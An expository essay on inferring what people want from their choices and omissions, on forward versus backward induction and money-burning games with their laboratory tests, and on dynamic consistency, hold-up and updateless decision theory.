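To interpret an omission, an agent has to know what else the person could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) turns this into a general method for learning what people want. The agent lists the options the person had, including those nobody mentioned, and works out what each would have led to. It then assumes that the person was more likely to choose an option with a better result. When someone can either switch a robot off or leave it alone, leaving it alone leads to whatever the robot was about to do. For these two options, the method relates the probability of leaving the robot alone to the value of its action in the same way as the off-switch game does for an error-prone human.

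The method also explains why people do not take instructions literally. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. But if the speaker had wanted it to stand still, she would have said so. Her choice of a different instruction is evidence that she wants it to go somewhere.

When a person can give feedback in several ways, her choice among them is also informative. Jeon and colleagues test this with a simulated robot that crosses a grid towards a goal, with lava in the way. A person can switch the robot off or push it onto a different path. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 10, each square of lava subtracts L, and the robot's planned path crosses four squares of lava. If the person can only switch it off or leave it alone, switching it off shows that 10 − 4L is less than 0, so L is more than 2.5. If she could also have pushed it onto a path with two squares of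 lava, switching it off shows that 10 − 2L is less than 0 as well, so L is more than 5. The robot learns more in the second case because it knows she chose not to push it. If she had pushed it onto the shorter crossing, it could have inferred that reaching the goal is worth crossing two squares of lava, so L is less than 5.

In the simulations, robots that reasoned this way did better than robots that ignored the unused kind of feedback, and their advantage grew as the simulated people chose between the two kinds more carefully. When the people chose at random, there was nothing to learn from their choice, and a robot that assumed they had chosen deliberately did much worse. The same mistake is a serious risk outside a simulation, because the agent has to guess which options a person considered. If the wholesaler writes to ask for larger type on the invoices, he seems to have decided against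 cancelling the project, but he may not have considered cancelling because he thinks the contract doesn't let him.

### What people left unbroken

People also reveal what they want through the condition of the places where they live and work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door but does not mention the vase in its way. The robot should not infer from her silence that she doesn't care about the vase, since people who care about vases often forget to say so. It can learn more from the fact that she hasn't broken the vase, because she has been walking around the room for some time and would probably have broken it by now if she didn't mind doing so.

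Shah and colleagues' program tests many possible sets of aims for Alice. For each set, it calculates how someone with those aims would probably have behaved before the robot arrived, and how likely that behaviour was to leave the room as the robot found it. It then selects the set that best explains the state of the room, allowing for each set's prior probability, and combines those aims with the robot's instructions.

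They tested the program in small grid worlds against three robots: one that only followed its instructions, one that avoided changing anything, and one that avoided closing off future possibilities. The first robot walked through the vase, while the program and the other two robots went around it. In another room, where a toy train was running on a track, the robot that avoided changes broke the train at once, because a broken train stops moving. The program had evidence that Alice had kept the train intact, but none that she wanted it in a particular place.

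The program also began to pick apples without any instruction when it found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, and one of the two spare batteries was already gone. The program inferred that Alice had used the missing one for the train, so it delivered the other. Both cautious robots let the train stop when their instructions mentioned only the door, because they treated using up a battery as damage.

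The program failed when the vase stood in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to visit. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the program learned nothing about her preferences and the robot broke it. The program did better when it did not know where Alice had started. It then considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and treated the intact vase as evidence that she had avoided breaking it. The robot saved the vase, but the program's inference relied on an opportunity to break it that Alice never had.

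Time affects these inferences in two ways. Suppose a careless person has a 5% chance of breaking a vase on any day and a careful person never breaks it. If the owner is equally likely to be either, an intact vase raises the probability that she is careful to 63% after ten days and 96% after sixty. But if she has picked only two apples in sixty days, she probably doesn't care much about apples. Shah and colleagues found both effects when they made the program assume that Alice had been there longer than she really had. It still learned what to avoid but became worse at learning what she wanted done.

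All these tests took place in tiny worlds whose rules the program knew, and the researchers wrote the list of features by hand. In a real house, an agent would have to work out which features people had preserved on purpose and which they had just never happened to change. Some things people care about a great deal would also leave no trace in their behaviour. Everyone wants the air to contain oxygen, but the program could not infer this from the state of the atmosphere, because people did not put the oxygen there.

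## Do past moves in a game show what a player will do next?

The contractor used the client's silence to estimate what the client wanted. Sometimes he also needs to predict what the client will do next, which may depend on what the client expects of him. Game theorists have two ways to make such predictions. A player who reasons by backward induction takes the past as given and thinks only about what the others will do from now on. A player who reasons by forward induction looks for a sensible reason why the others moved as they did, and uses it to predict their next moves. Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, notes that theorists have no agreed precise definition of forward induction, and agree on one for backward induction only in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

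Backward induction treats each remaining part of a game as if it had just begun, much as separability does for a single person's decisions. Forward induction drops this assumption, because what players expect of each other at a given point may depend on the moves that led there.

### Turning down a sure payoff

Suppose that two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. If both choose A, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Economists call this kind of game a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, meaning that neither player could gain by switching alone. In another equilibrium, each player picks their favourite five times in six, and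 each gets only 5/6 on average because they often choose differently.

Now suppose that player 1 can take a sure 2 instead of playing, and player 2 sees her turn it down. If she meant to choose B, she could get at most 1, so she should have taken the 2. If she meant to choose A, she could get 5, so turning down the 2 made sense if she thought he was more than 40% likely to choose A. Player 2 should therefore expect her to choose A, and choose A himself. She can foresee this, so she plays and gets 5.

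Backward induction also allows an outcome in which both players expect to settle on B, so she takes the 2 because she would get only 1 by playing. If she plays anyway, he regards it as a slip and still chooses B. This is consistent with backward induction because both choosing B is an equilibrium of the remaining game. Man (2009), in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, concludes that players who use forward induction can't treat the rest of a game as a separate game, because how they reached it carries information about their plans. Man sees no good reason to make them discard that information.

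### Burning money

In the outside-option game, player 1 reveals her plan by giving up something valuable. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) shows that having the opportunity to do so can be enough. In the paper's example, player 1 has no guaranteed payoff of 2 to fall back on, but she can publicly destroy 2 units of her own payoff before the game begins. The table gives her payoff first and player 2's second.

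| | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| She burns nothing | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |
| She burns 2 | 3, 1 | −1, 5 | −2, 0 |

If she burned 2 and then chose B, she would get −1 at best. She could get at least 0 by choosing B without burning anything, so burning and then choosing B would never make sense. If player 2 sees her burn, he can infer that she will choose A, and he should choose A too. Burning therefore secures her 3.

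Suppose she doesn't burn. Choosing B would then get her at most 1, when she could have secured 3 by burning. So she must mean to choose A. Player 2 again chooses A, and Player 1 gets 5 without burning anything.

The burned money is a sunk cost that player 1 can ignore, since it lowers all her payoffs by 2. It matters to player 2 only as evidence of her plan, but he would expect A whether or not she burned it, so he could have expected A before she did anything. His confidence comes from knowing that she could have burned money. Ben-Porath and Dekel acknowledge in a footnote that it is therefore imprecise to say that she signals her plan.

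The argument sometimes needs more steps. In another of their games, both players get 90 if both choose A, 72 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Without burning any money, Player 1 can guarantee herself an average of 40 by choosing at random in the right proportions. Burning money rules out B only if she burns at least 32, because B then gives her at most 40. Burning 32 and choosing A would get her 58. But this is less than 72, so if she doesn't burn, she may still be planning to choose B.

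The argument works if she can also burn 15. Burning 15 and choosing B would give her at most 57, which is less than the 58 she could have secured by burning 32. Burning 15 therefore also shows that she will choose A, and secures her 75. Burning nothing and choosing B would give her at most 72, so burning nothing now shows that she will choose A too. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove a general result for games with a finite number of strategies. If player 1 has a single favourite outcome, player 2 would lose by switching away from it on his own, and player 1 can burn money in small enough steps, then repeatedly deleting inferior strategies leaves only her favourite outcome, with nothing burned.

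### When the other player can answer

The result holds only if just one player can burn money. Suppose that after player 1 turns down the outside option of 2, player 2 can burn 2 of his own before they choose.

He would never burn and then choose A, because that would leave him with −1 at best, and he could get at least 0 by choosing A without burning. So if he burns, she can infer that he will choose B. Her best reply is to choose B too, which gives her 1 and leaves him with 3. If he doesn't burn, he should still expect her to choose A, and the most he can get is 1, so he burns. Player 1 can foresee that playing will bring her only 1, so she takes the sure 2.

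Turning down the 2 no longer shows that she will choose A, because she can change her plan after seeing his reply. Ben-Porath and Dekel say that any signal of a future action can be met with this kind of counter-signal. If the players burn money in turn before the original coordination game, the one who can burn last has the advantage.

Competition can also make burning money very wasteful. Van Damme (1990), in *Signaling and Forward Induction in a Market Entry Context*, describes two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm that enters alone earns 1, and if both enter, both lose money. If only one firm can advertise, at a cost of less than 1, forward induction gives it the market without any advertising. If both can advertise at the same time and the cost is 0.2, each advertises 80% of the time in the only symmetric outcome that survives forward induction.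 An advertiser then has a 20% chance of being the only one and winning the market. That chance is worth 0.2, which just covers the cost, so neither firm makes any profit on average.

Counter-signals do not threaten inferences about facts a player can't change. In the economist Michael Spence's model, an able worker pays for an education that teaches her nothing useful, because a less able worker would find it too expensive. The employer learns about her ability, which his response can't change. The contractor's inference from his client's silence is similar, since he wants to know how much the software is worth to the client. It would be riskier to infer from the same silence that the client will agree to pay an extra $10,000 next month, because the client can decide after seeing what the contractor does.

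Even when a cost reveals a fixed trait, interpreting it requires knowing the player's plan. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) considers a defender whose resolve may be high or low. Without advance commitment, a highly resolved defender burns just enough money to prevent a less resolved one from imitating it. But if the defender can commit to a rule before learning how resolved it is, it only needs to ensure that the two types act differently. The cheapest such rule is to burn a small amount when resolve is low and nothing when it is high, so anyone who knows the rule will take burning money as a sign of low resolve.

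### Slips, false beliefs and conventions

Forward and backward induction can lead a player to opposite replies to a surprising move. In an example from Perea, player 1 can take 3 or enter a game in which she can get more than 3 only if player 2 makes a foolish choice. She should take the 3, but suppose she enters. If player 2 reasons by backward induction, he treats her entry as a mistake and expects her to play sensibly from then on. If he reasons by forward induction, he assumes she had a reason to enter, and the only possible reason is that she expects him to choose foolishly. He should then expect her to make the move that would exploit such a choice, so his best reply is different.

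So someone using forward induction can still assume that a player acted rationally, by also assuming that she had a false belief. Whether a false belief explains her move better than a slip does depends on which is more common among such players, and this cannot be determined from the payoffs alone.

Players may also know too much about each other's beliefs for forward induction to work. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, imagine a country where it is obvious to all that everyone drives on the right. If you meet someone driving on the left, you can't explain it by supposing he expected you to drive on the left too.

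In the outside-option game, suppose that by a well-known convention player 2 goes for his own favourite outcome, so everyone knows that player 1 expects him to choose B. If she turns down the 2 anyway, he can't explain it as a sensible attempt to get 5. He may decide that she is irrational and choose B as the convention says. She therefore takes the 2, an outcome that standard forward induction rules out. Battigalli and Friedenberg show that this is still forward induction, because each player looks for a rational explanation of the other's moves among the beliefs that the convention permits.

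Van Damme's broader doubt is that a simple model may allow only one sensible explanation of a surprising move, while a richer model of the same situation will often allow several. Someone who turns down a sure payment may dislike the person offering it, or may not have read the offer. The outside-option game leaves out such possibilities, but an agent interpreting a real principal's behaviour has to consider them.

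### Can the two be reconciled?

Theorists use solution concepts to identify the strategies rational players could choose or the outcomes they could reach. Sequential equilibrium, a standard concept based on backward induction, requires each player's strategy to be the best available at every point, given the player's beliefs there. In Perea's version, common belief in future rationality, players believe that everyone will choose rationally from now on, that everyone else believes this too, and so on, but they need not find a rational explanation for earlier moves. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory also makes little use of unexpected moves. According to van Damme, a player who sees one keeps the same probabilities as before.

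The leading concept based purely on forward induction is extensive-form rationalizability, which David Pearce introduced in 1984. Players adopt the most rational explanation that fits each move they see. If the move could have come from someone who was rational and believed the others were rational, they assume that it did. Otherwise they look for an explanation that assumes rationality but not that belief. In *On forward induction in money-burning games*, Shimoji (2002) found that this concept gives the same unique outcome as Ben-Porath and Dekel's deletion procedure in their money-burning games.

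Other theorists add forward induction to equilibrium. Govindan and Wilson (2009), in *On Forward Induction*, ask whether an outcome holds up if surprised players still believe the others are following strategies that could be optimal in some equilibrium with that outcome. In the outside-option game, the outcome in which player 1 takes the 2 fails this test, because player 2 would have to believe that she might turn down the 2 and then choose B, which is never optimal. But Perea, in *Forward Induction Reasoning versus Equilibrium Reasoning*, argues that the two approaches are incompatible in most games of interest. In equilibrium, a player believes that others are right about his beliefs, whereas a player using forward induction may be able to explain others' behaviour only by supposing that they are wrong about his.

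Forward and backward induction conflict less over where a game will end. When players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two choices, extensive-form rationalizability leads to the same outcome as backward induction. *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) reaches a similar result with a procedure that needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes. In 2010 Perea also conjectured that, in any game, backward induction allows every outcome that forward induction does, and *Forward Induction in a Backward Inductive Manner* (Meier and Perea, 2024) proved it. In the outside-option game, for example, backward induction allows player 1 to end up with either 2 or 5, and forward induction allows only 5.

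They can still disagree about what a player should do after a move that nobody should have made. Meier and Perea propose applying forward induction to the last period of a game first, then to the last two, and so on back to the beginning. Their method predicts the same outcomes as ordinary forward induction but sometimes different reactions to surprises. Its advantage over ordinary forward induction is that a player who learns of earlier moves he had not known about may refine his conclusions but never has to abandon them completely.

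### Outside options in the laboratory

Several experiments in the 1990s found that people who gave up an outside option were more likely to get their preferred outcome in the game that followed, but it is less clear that forward induction was the reason. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one of two players choose between taking a guaranteed payoff and playing a battle-of-the-sexes game. The option changed how people played, but the experiment gave forward induction only limited support. Giving only one player the option also singled her out, which may have made her favourite outcome the obvious one for both to choose.

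Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) tested forward induction in a game about entering a market. In one version, theory predicted that the new entrant would have the advantage, but the established firm tended to keep the market. The researchers still found strong evidence that forward induction affected most participants. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, a 2016 experiment, people played against a computer that had given up a prize. Their choices were consistent with forward induction but did not prove that they had used it.

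Concern for fairness complicates such tests. Balkenborg and Nagel studied an outside-option game in which forward and backward induction conflict. They found that theories of fairness, using values from other experiments, predict that forward induction should play no role in their game and that sufficiently selfish players should take the outside option. Someone who takes a sure payment may therefore still understand forward induction. She may also doubt that the other player understands it. In 2016 Evdokimov and Rustichini asked people about their reasoning in a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many first movers saw how their choice could act as a signal but were not confident that the other player would understand it.

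### Burning money in the laboratory

Burning money has had less experimental support. In an experiment that Huck and Müller published in 2005, players burned money only about 6% of the time. The first mover gained an advantage when the game appeared as a sequence of moves, but not when it appeared as a single table of payoffs. She gained a similar advantage when she chose between two identical copies of the game, a choice that can't reveal anything about her plans.

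In 2013 Beck and colleagues found that an option to burn money did not raise players' payoffs, whether or not they used it. Blume and colleagues had more success in 2017, when they let players send a message about their next move along with burning money. But even a slightly higher cost made people burn money much less often.

An experiment in Wrocław, published in 2019, was designed to make the reasoning easier. The 96 students played for sets of circles and squares on a screen. They first played 16 practice rounds without the option to burn points, then 16 rounds with it. In one version of the game, the first player got 6 points if she secured her favourite outcome, 4 if the second player secured his, and 3 if they failed to coordinate. She could burn one point beforehand, which reduced these payoffs to 5, 3 and 2. Since she could be sure of 3 without burning, burning made sense only if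 she expected to get 5.

In a control group, the first player pressed one of two keys without knowing which would burn the point, so burning could not reveal her plans. This control separates the effect of forward induction from any advantage of moving first.

First players who could burn deliberately did so in 37.5% of rounds. They got their favourite outcome in 38% of rounds after burning and 12% after not burning, and burning had much less effect in the control group. An eye tracker followed one student in each session. In 62.5% of rounds in the deliberate condition, the tracked second players looked at the version of the game that the first player had turned down, compared with 14.1% in the accidental condition. When they looked in the deliberate condition, the first player got the favourite outcome in 69% of rounds with burning and 3.7% without it, though these figures come from only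 about 40 rounds.

The evidence that players also learn from a decision not to burn was weaker. First players who chose not to burn got their favourite outcome in 12% of rounds, compared with 8% when chance had decided against burning. But the second player got his own favourite in 50% of rounds when the first player chose not to burn, compared with 41% in the practice rounds without the option. Some second players may have taken the choice as a sign that the first player would give way, the opposite of what Ben-Porath and Dekel's argument predicts.

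Burning also seems not to have helped. With the payoffs above, these frequencies imply that first players averaged about 3.85 points when they did not burn and at most 3.76 when they did.

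## What goes wrong for an agent that always ignores the past?

An agent that follows the bygones principle can choose the best plan available and later have no reason to carry it out. Sometimes the agent's own preferences cause this. In other cases nothing is wrong with its preferences, but other people can foresee what it will do later and treat it worse as a result.

### One treat and two children

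The best-known example comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either, because a toss is fair. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins.

The mother can now give the treat to Abigail or toss again. She had both options at the start and preferred to toss. If she looks only ahead, the first toss doesn't count, so she should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every later toss, so neither child ever gets the treat.

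Most people think the mother should give Abigail the treat once Abigail has won the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why a second toss could be unfair. Suppose the mother tosses again because Abigail won, but would have given Benjamin the treat if he had won. Benjamin's overall chance is then ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abigail's is ¼. If the mother would toss again whoever won, the children's chances stay equal, but she never stops tossing.

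This explanation depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, which the bygones principle requires her to ignore. The principle's defenders can reply that she has described the outcomes in too little detail. If she cares about fairness, "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". She can bring about the better one by handing over the treat now, so she has no reason to toss again. This saves the principle in the same way as redescribing waste did for the opera-goer. It also weakens the principle in the same way, because a principle that allows any history into the outcomes forbids very little. Bradley and Stefánsson accept either description, but say that the more detailed one may satisfy the principle only in form.

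Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, suggest that the example is more relevant to fairness than to rational choice under uncertainty. But the same difficulty can arise for someone who cares only about her own money.

### From separability to expected utility

In Allais's problem, many people take the certain $1 million in the first pair of options but the riskier option in the second. Suppose each choice comes in two stages. The organiser first draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. If the number is 89 or lower, the game ends, and the player gets $1 million in the first version and nothing in the second. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

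Before the draw, a player with these preferences plans to take the certain million in the first version and the gamble in the second. But if she gets to choose, she faces the same options in both. A player who looks only ahead will make the same choice in both, so she will abandon one of her plans.

The economist Peter Hammond showed in the 1980s that this is a general problem. Suppose that an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q when it chooses between them on their own. Now put that choice in a larger tree, where the agent reaches it with probability α and otherwise gets a third lottery, r. Separability requires the agent to pick p if it reaches the choice. Dynamic consistency requires its original plan to agree with what it will do. So at the start it must have preferred

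αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r.

Since this holds for every r and every α above zero, the agent satisfies the independence axiom. If its preferences are also continuous, a standard theorem shows that it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Hammond (2026) notes in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that without continuity an agent could have lexicographic preferences. It might, for example, minimise its risk of death before considering anything else.

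The argument also assumes what Bradley and Stefánsson call Reduction, which means valuing a plan as one would value a single lottery with the same chances of the same outcomes. Anyone who rejects expected utility theory must therefore give up separability, dynamic consistency or Reduction. Hammond tries to rule out one of these options by considering only what the agent does at each point, so that there is no earlier plan for its behaviour to contradict.

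Machina gives up separability. According to Gul and Lantto, he argues that a risk does not become irrelevant just because it is over, since the person who ran it has borne it, much as she might have consumed a meal. The player in the first version has just missed a million she was very likely to win, and this may reasonably affect how she feels about gambling now.

Gul and Lantto therefore look for a weaker requirement that even Machina might accept. If the agent's later options were all among its original ones, and still include one that was best at the start, the agent has no reason to be disappointed or elated, so that option should still be best. Gul and Lantto prove that, for a dynamically consistent agent with continuous preferences that always prefers better odds, this requirement is equivalent to a property called betweenness. If an agent with this property is indifferent between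 two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two.

Betweenness allows many of the choices that expected utility theory rules out, including some like those in Allais's problem. But the mother violates it, because she is indifferent between the children and still prefers the toss. A second toss was the best of her original options, so even under the weaker requirement she must toss again.

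The departures from expected utility theory may also be smaller than they look. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, consider agents with smooth preferences that are dynamically consistent in Machina's sense. After a very unlikely event, these agents' preferences are almost those of an expected-utility maximiser. If an agent has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a choice, what it does there hardly changes its overall prospects, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch. Since almost any detailed history is improbable in advance, such an agent might behave like an expected-utility maximiser much of the time.

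Philosophers also disagree about whether breaking one's plans is irrational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that some people care about the prospects they face in themselves, and not only about where those prospects lead. If such a person ends up with less money than she could have had, she hasn't necessarily done badly by her own standards.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

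The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Ulysses to illustrate two ways an agent can respond when its later choices may conflict with its plans. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home. A naive Ulysses assumes he can follow any plan he likes, so he leaves himself untied and ends up staying on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses treats what he will want later as fixed, so he has himself tied to the mast and gets home, though with some humiliation.

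A resolute agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990, mainly for people whose preferences violate the independence axiom. It doesn't help Ulysses, because the Sirens' song changes what he wants.

Bradley and Stefánsson give an example in which the three approaches lead to different results. Suppose a mother can give a chocolate bar to Rose, or toss a coin between Ben and Grace and give the winner a slightly smaller bar. She prefers to toss because that gives two children a chance instead of one. But once the coin has landed, it can't give anyone a chance, and a mother who looks only ahead would rather give Rose the whole bar than give the winner the smaller one. A naive mother tosses the coin and then gives the bar to Rose, so the toss was pointless. A sophisticated mother foresees this and gives Rose the bar without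 tossing. A resolute mother tosses the coin and gives the winner the smaller bar.

Bradley and Stefánsson think the sophisticated mother is too pessimistic, since people often settle things with a coin toss and stick to the result. In their view, the toss benefited Ben and Grace by giving each a fair chance, and the mother would take that benefit away if she gave the bar to Rose. A mother who sees this can predict that she will still want to honour the toss afterwards, so she can be both sophisticated and resolute.

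The mother has a reason to stick to her plan, but not everyone does. Imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the chance of red is one third. They would also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because they know the chance of the first is two thirds. Suppose someone draws a ball, announces that it isn't green, and only then asks the player to choose between red and black. That choice is the same whichever pair of bets the player started with, so a player who looks only ahead must choose the same way in both cases and abandon one of the two plans.

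Here Bradley and Stefánsson think the player should abandon the plan. After the announcement, the chance of red could be anything from one third to one, so red no longer has the known chance that made it attractive. The earlier known chance didn't give anyone a benefit that the player could now undo, and sticking to the plan would only mean ignoring the announcement. Bradley and Stefánsson would give up Reduction in this case, because choosing after an announcement is different from placing a single bet. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the situations a person expects and plans for, not to ones that a theorist has picked. Understood this way, dynamic consistency is compatible with both separability and a dislike of unknown chances.

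The usual objection to resolute choice is that it seems to require people to act against their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that anyone who cares about keeping to a plan should count that concern among her preferences, in which case she is just doing what she now prefers when she sticks to the plan. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to cooperate when keeping to the plan is best for the earlier and later selves together. But this may not persuade a later self who has already received her share of the benefit.

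Sophisticated choice has drawbacks too. Suppose a player in the second version of the Allais game knows she will take the certain million if she gets the chance. Before the draw she prefers the gamble, so she would pay to have the certain million removed from her options. She may also pay to avoid free information for a similar reason. The mother with one treat should not want to learn how the coin landed before she has decided which child gets the treat on heads, because the toss would no longer be fair.

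An expected-utility maximiser avoids all these problems when outcomes depend only on its own choices and chance, as long as its aims don't change and it learns by conditioning. But it can still do badly when other people decide how to treat it by predicting what it will do.

### The tool that nobody makes

A supplier can make a special tool for a customer's factory. The tool would cost her 6 to make. It would be worth 10 to the customer and nothing to anyone else. If they agreed beforehand to share the gain of 4 equally, the customer would pay 8 and each would gain 2.

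Suppose instead that they settle the price after she has made the tool. The 6 is now sunk. They have 10 to share if they agree and nothing if they don't. With equal bargaining power, each gets 5, which leaves the supplier with a loss of 1. She can foresee this, so she doesn't make the tool. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Both would be following the bygones principle by ignoring the 6, and both lose as a result. The customer would happily have paid 8, but the supplier knows that the customer will bargain as if the tool had cost nothing. Promising to pay 8 doesn't help the customer if he will treat his promise as a bygone too.

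A contract that fixes the price at 8 would solve the problem, but it is hard to write if the two can't specify in advance what the tool must do, or if a court couldn't tell whether it works. Another buyer would also help. If someone else would pay v for the tool, the supplier can insist on v and share the remaining 10 − v equally, which gives her 5 + v/2. She covers her costs as long as v is at least 2.

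The prospect of future orders can have the same effect. Suppose the customer has promised 8, and the supplier will never work for him again if he pays only 5. Breaking the promise saves him 3, but he loses the 2 he would have gained from each later order. If there is a 60% chance of another order after each one, he can expect 1.5 more orders, worth 3 in total, which equals what he saves. If the chance is higher, he has a forward-looking reason to pay the 8.

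They could also solve the problem by letting the past count. If both thought the supplier should first recover her 6, they would split the other 4 equally, and she would get 8. Equal division of the whole 10 is an assumption about how people bargain, and rationality alone does not require it. The customer might even infer from her spending, by forward induction, that she won't accept less than 6.

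### A commitment nobody made

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her, say, $1,000 once they arrive. The traveller has no money with him and no way to make his promise binding, but the driver is good at telling whether people mean what they say. If he considers only what his choices will bring him from now on, he won't pay once he is in town, because he will already have had the lift and paying will bring him nothing more. The driver can tell this while they are still in the desert, so she leaves him there.

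Suppose that his life is worth $1,000,000 to him, and that the driver correctly predicts whether he will pay with probability p. Someone who pays is rescued with probability p and gains $999,000. Someone who doesn't pay is rescued only if she misjudges him, with probability 1 − p, and then gains the full $1,000,000. Paying is the better policy if

p × 999,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000,

which holds if p is more than about 50.03%. The driver has to be only slightly better than a coin toss.

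In the earlier decision trees, an expected-utility maximiser could ignore the branches it had passed because its later choice made no difference to what happened on them. Here, how he is disposed to act in town affects whether he gets out of the desert at all, so the passed branches no longer cancel out of the calculation.

Blackmail has a similar structure. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish some letters, which would cost the victim 50, unless she pays him 10. If she expects him to carry out the threat, she does better by paying. But a blackmailer has less reason to threaten someone who never pays. Suppose he threatens everyone he expects to pay, but only a fraction q of those he expects to refuse. People who pay then lose 10, and people who refuse lose 50q on average. Refusing is the better policy if q is less than 20%.

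For the threat to work, the blackmailer must also let the past count. He gains nothing by publishing the letters after she has refused, so if he considered only the future and publishing took any effort, he would not carry out the threat.

The traveller and the victim would both have benefited from binding themselves beforehand. Nozick's theatre-goer does something like this when she buys her tickets early. But people often don't foresee such a situation, or can't bind themselves even if they do. Under the updateless rule, they act as if they had bound themselves.

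### The updateless rule

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. A policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. The agent finds the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where P(w) is the probability it gave to each possible world w before observing anything, and U(w, π) is how well things go in that world if it follows the policy. After making an observation, it does what the policy says. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would instead replace P(w) with its probability given the observation, and then choose the best action.

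An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because its policy can assign different actions to different observations, such as taking an umbrella when it sees rain. But it still gives weight to worlds it now knows are not its own. So the traveller pays in town and the victim refuses the blackmailer, even though neither has made a commitment. A mother whose preferences ranked whole policies could also use the rule, and she would give the treat to the winner of the first toss.

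The rule also has more surprising implications. Imagine that a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, you know that paying will cost you $100 and bring you nothing. Under the updateless rule, you should still pay. It is easier to see why the traveller should pay, because he got a lift for his money.

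The philosopher Will MacAskill has a more extreme example. You must take one of two open boxes. The one on the right costs $100 to take. The one on the left is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if he expected you to take the right one. He is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You look into the left box and see a bomb. Beforehand, the best policy was to always take the left box, since it saves $100 and almost never kills anyone. But if you follow that policy strictly, you take the left box and die. Many philosophers regard this as a decisive objection.

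*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions: what to do now, and which commitments it would have been good to make. The distinction is helpful, but it leaves open which question should determine what someone looking at the bomb does.

### The Binding Principle

Defenders of the standard theory can say that the traveller was unlucky, not irrational. He would have bound himself if he could, and his trouble comes from being unable to. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds this idea in a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and calls it the Binding Principle. It holds that if a decision theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

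In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. He offers Eve half the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever else she does, she is better off accepting each piece. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to a plan, she might take the first hundred pieces and stay in Eden with almost the whole apple.

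Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. If Eve could bind herself, she would have more options and so would face a different problem. How well a theory handles that problem is no evidence of how well it handles this one. Being able to bind oneself is useful, but so is knowing everything, and we wouldn't excuse a theory that gave terrible advice to everyone who didn't know everything.

He compares the principle to a defence of causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause. Suppose Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. As soon as the man decides on one city, he has reason to prefer the other. Some defenders reply that he could decide by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Meacham objects that this gives the man an option he didn't have in the original case.

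He accepts the weaker principle that a bad result should not count against any particular decision theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this doesn't help the standard theory, because other theories do avoid the result without binding. One is what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs and aims. This theory is very close to the updateless rule, and it doesn't require unusual willpower or any earlier commitment or plan.

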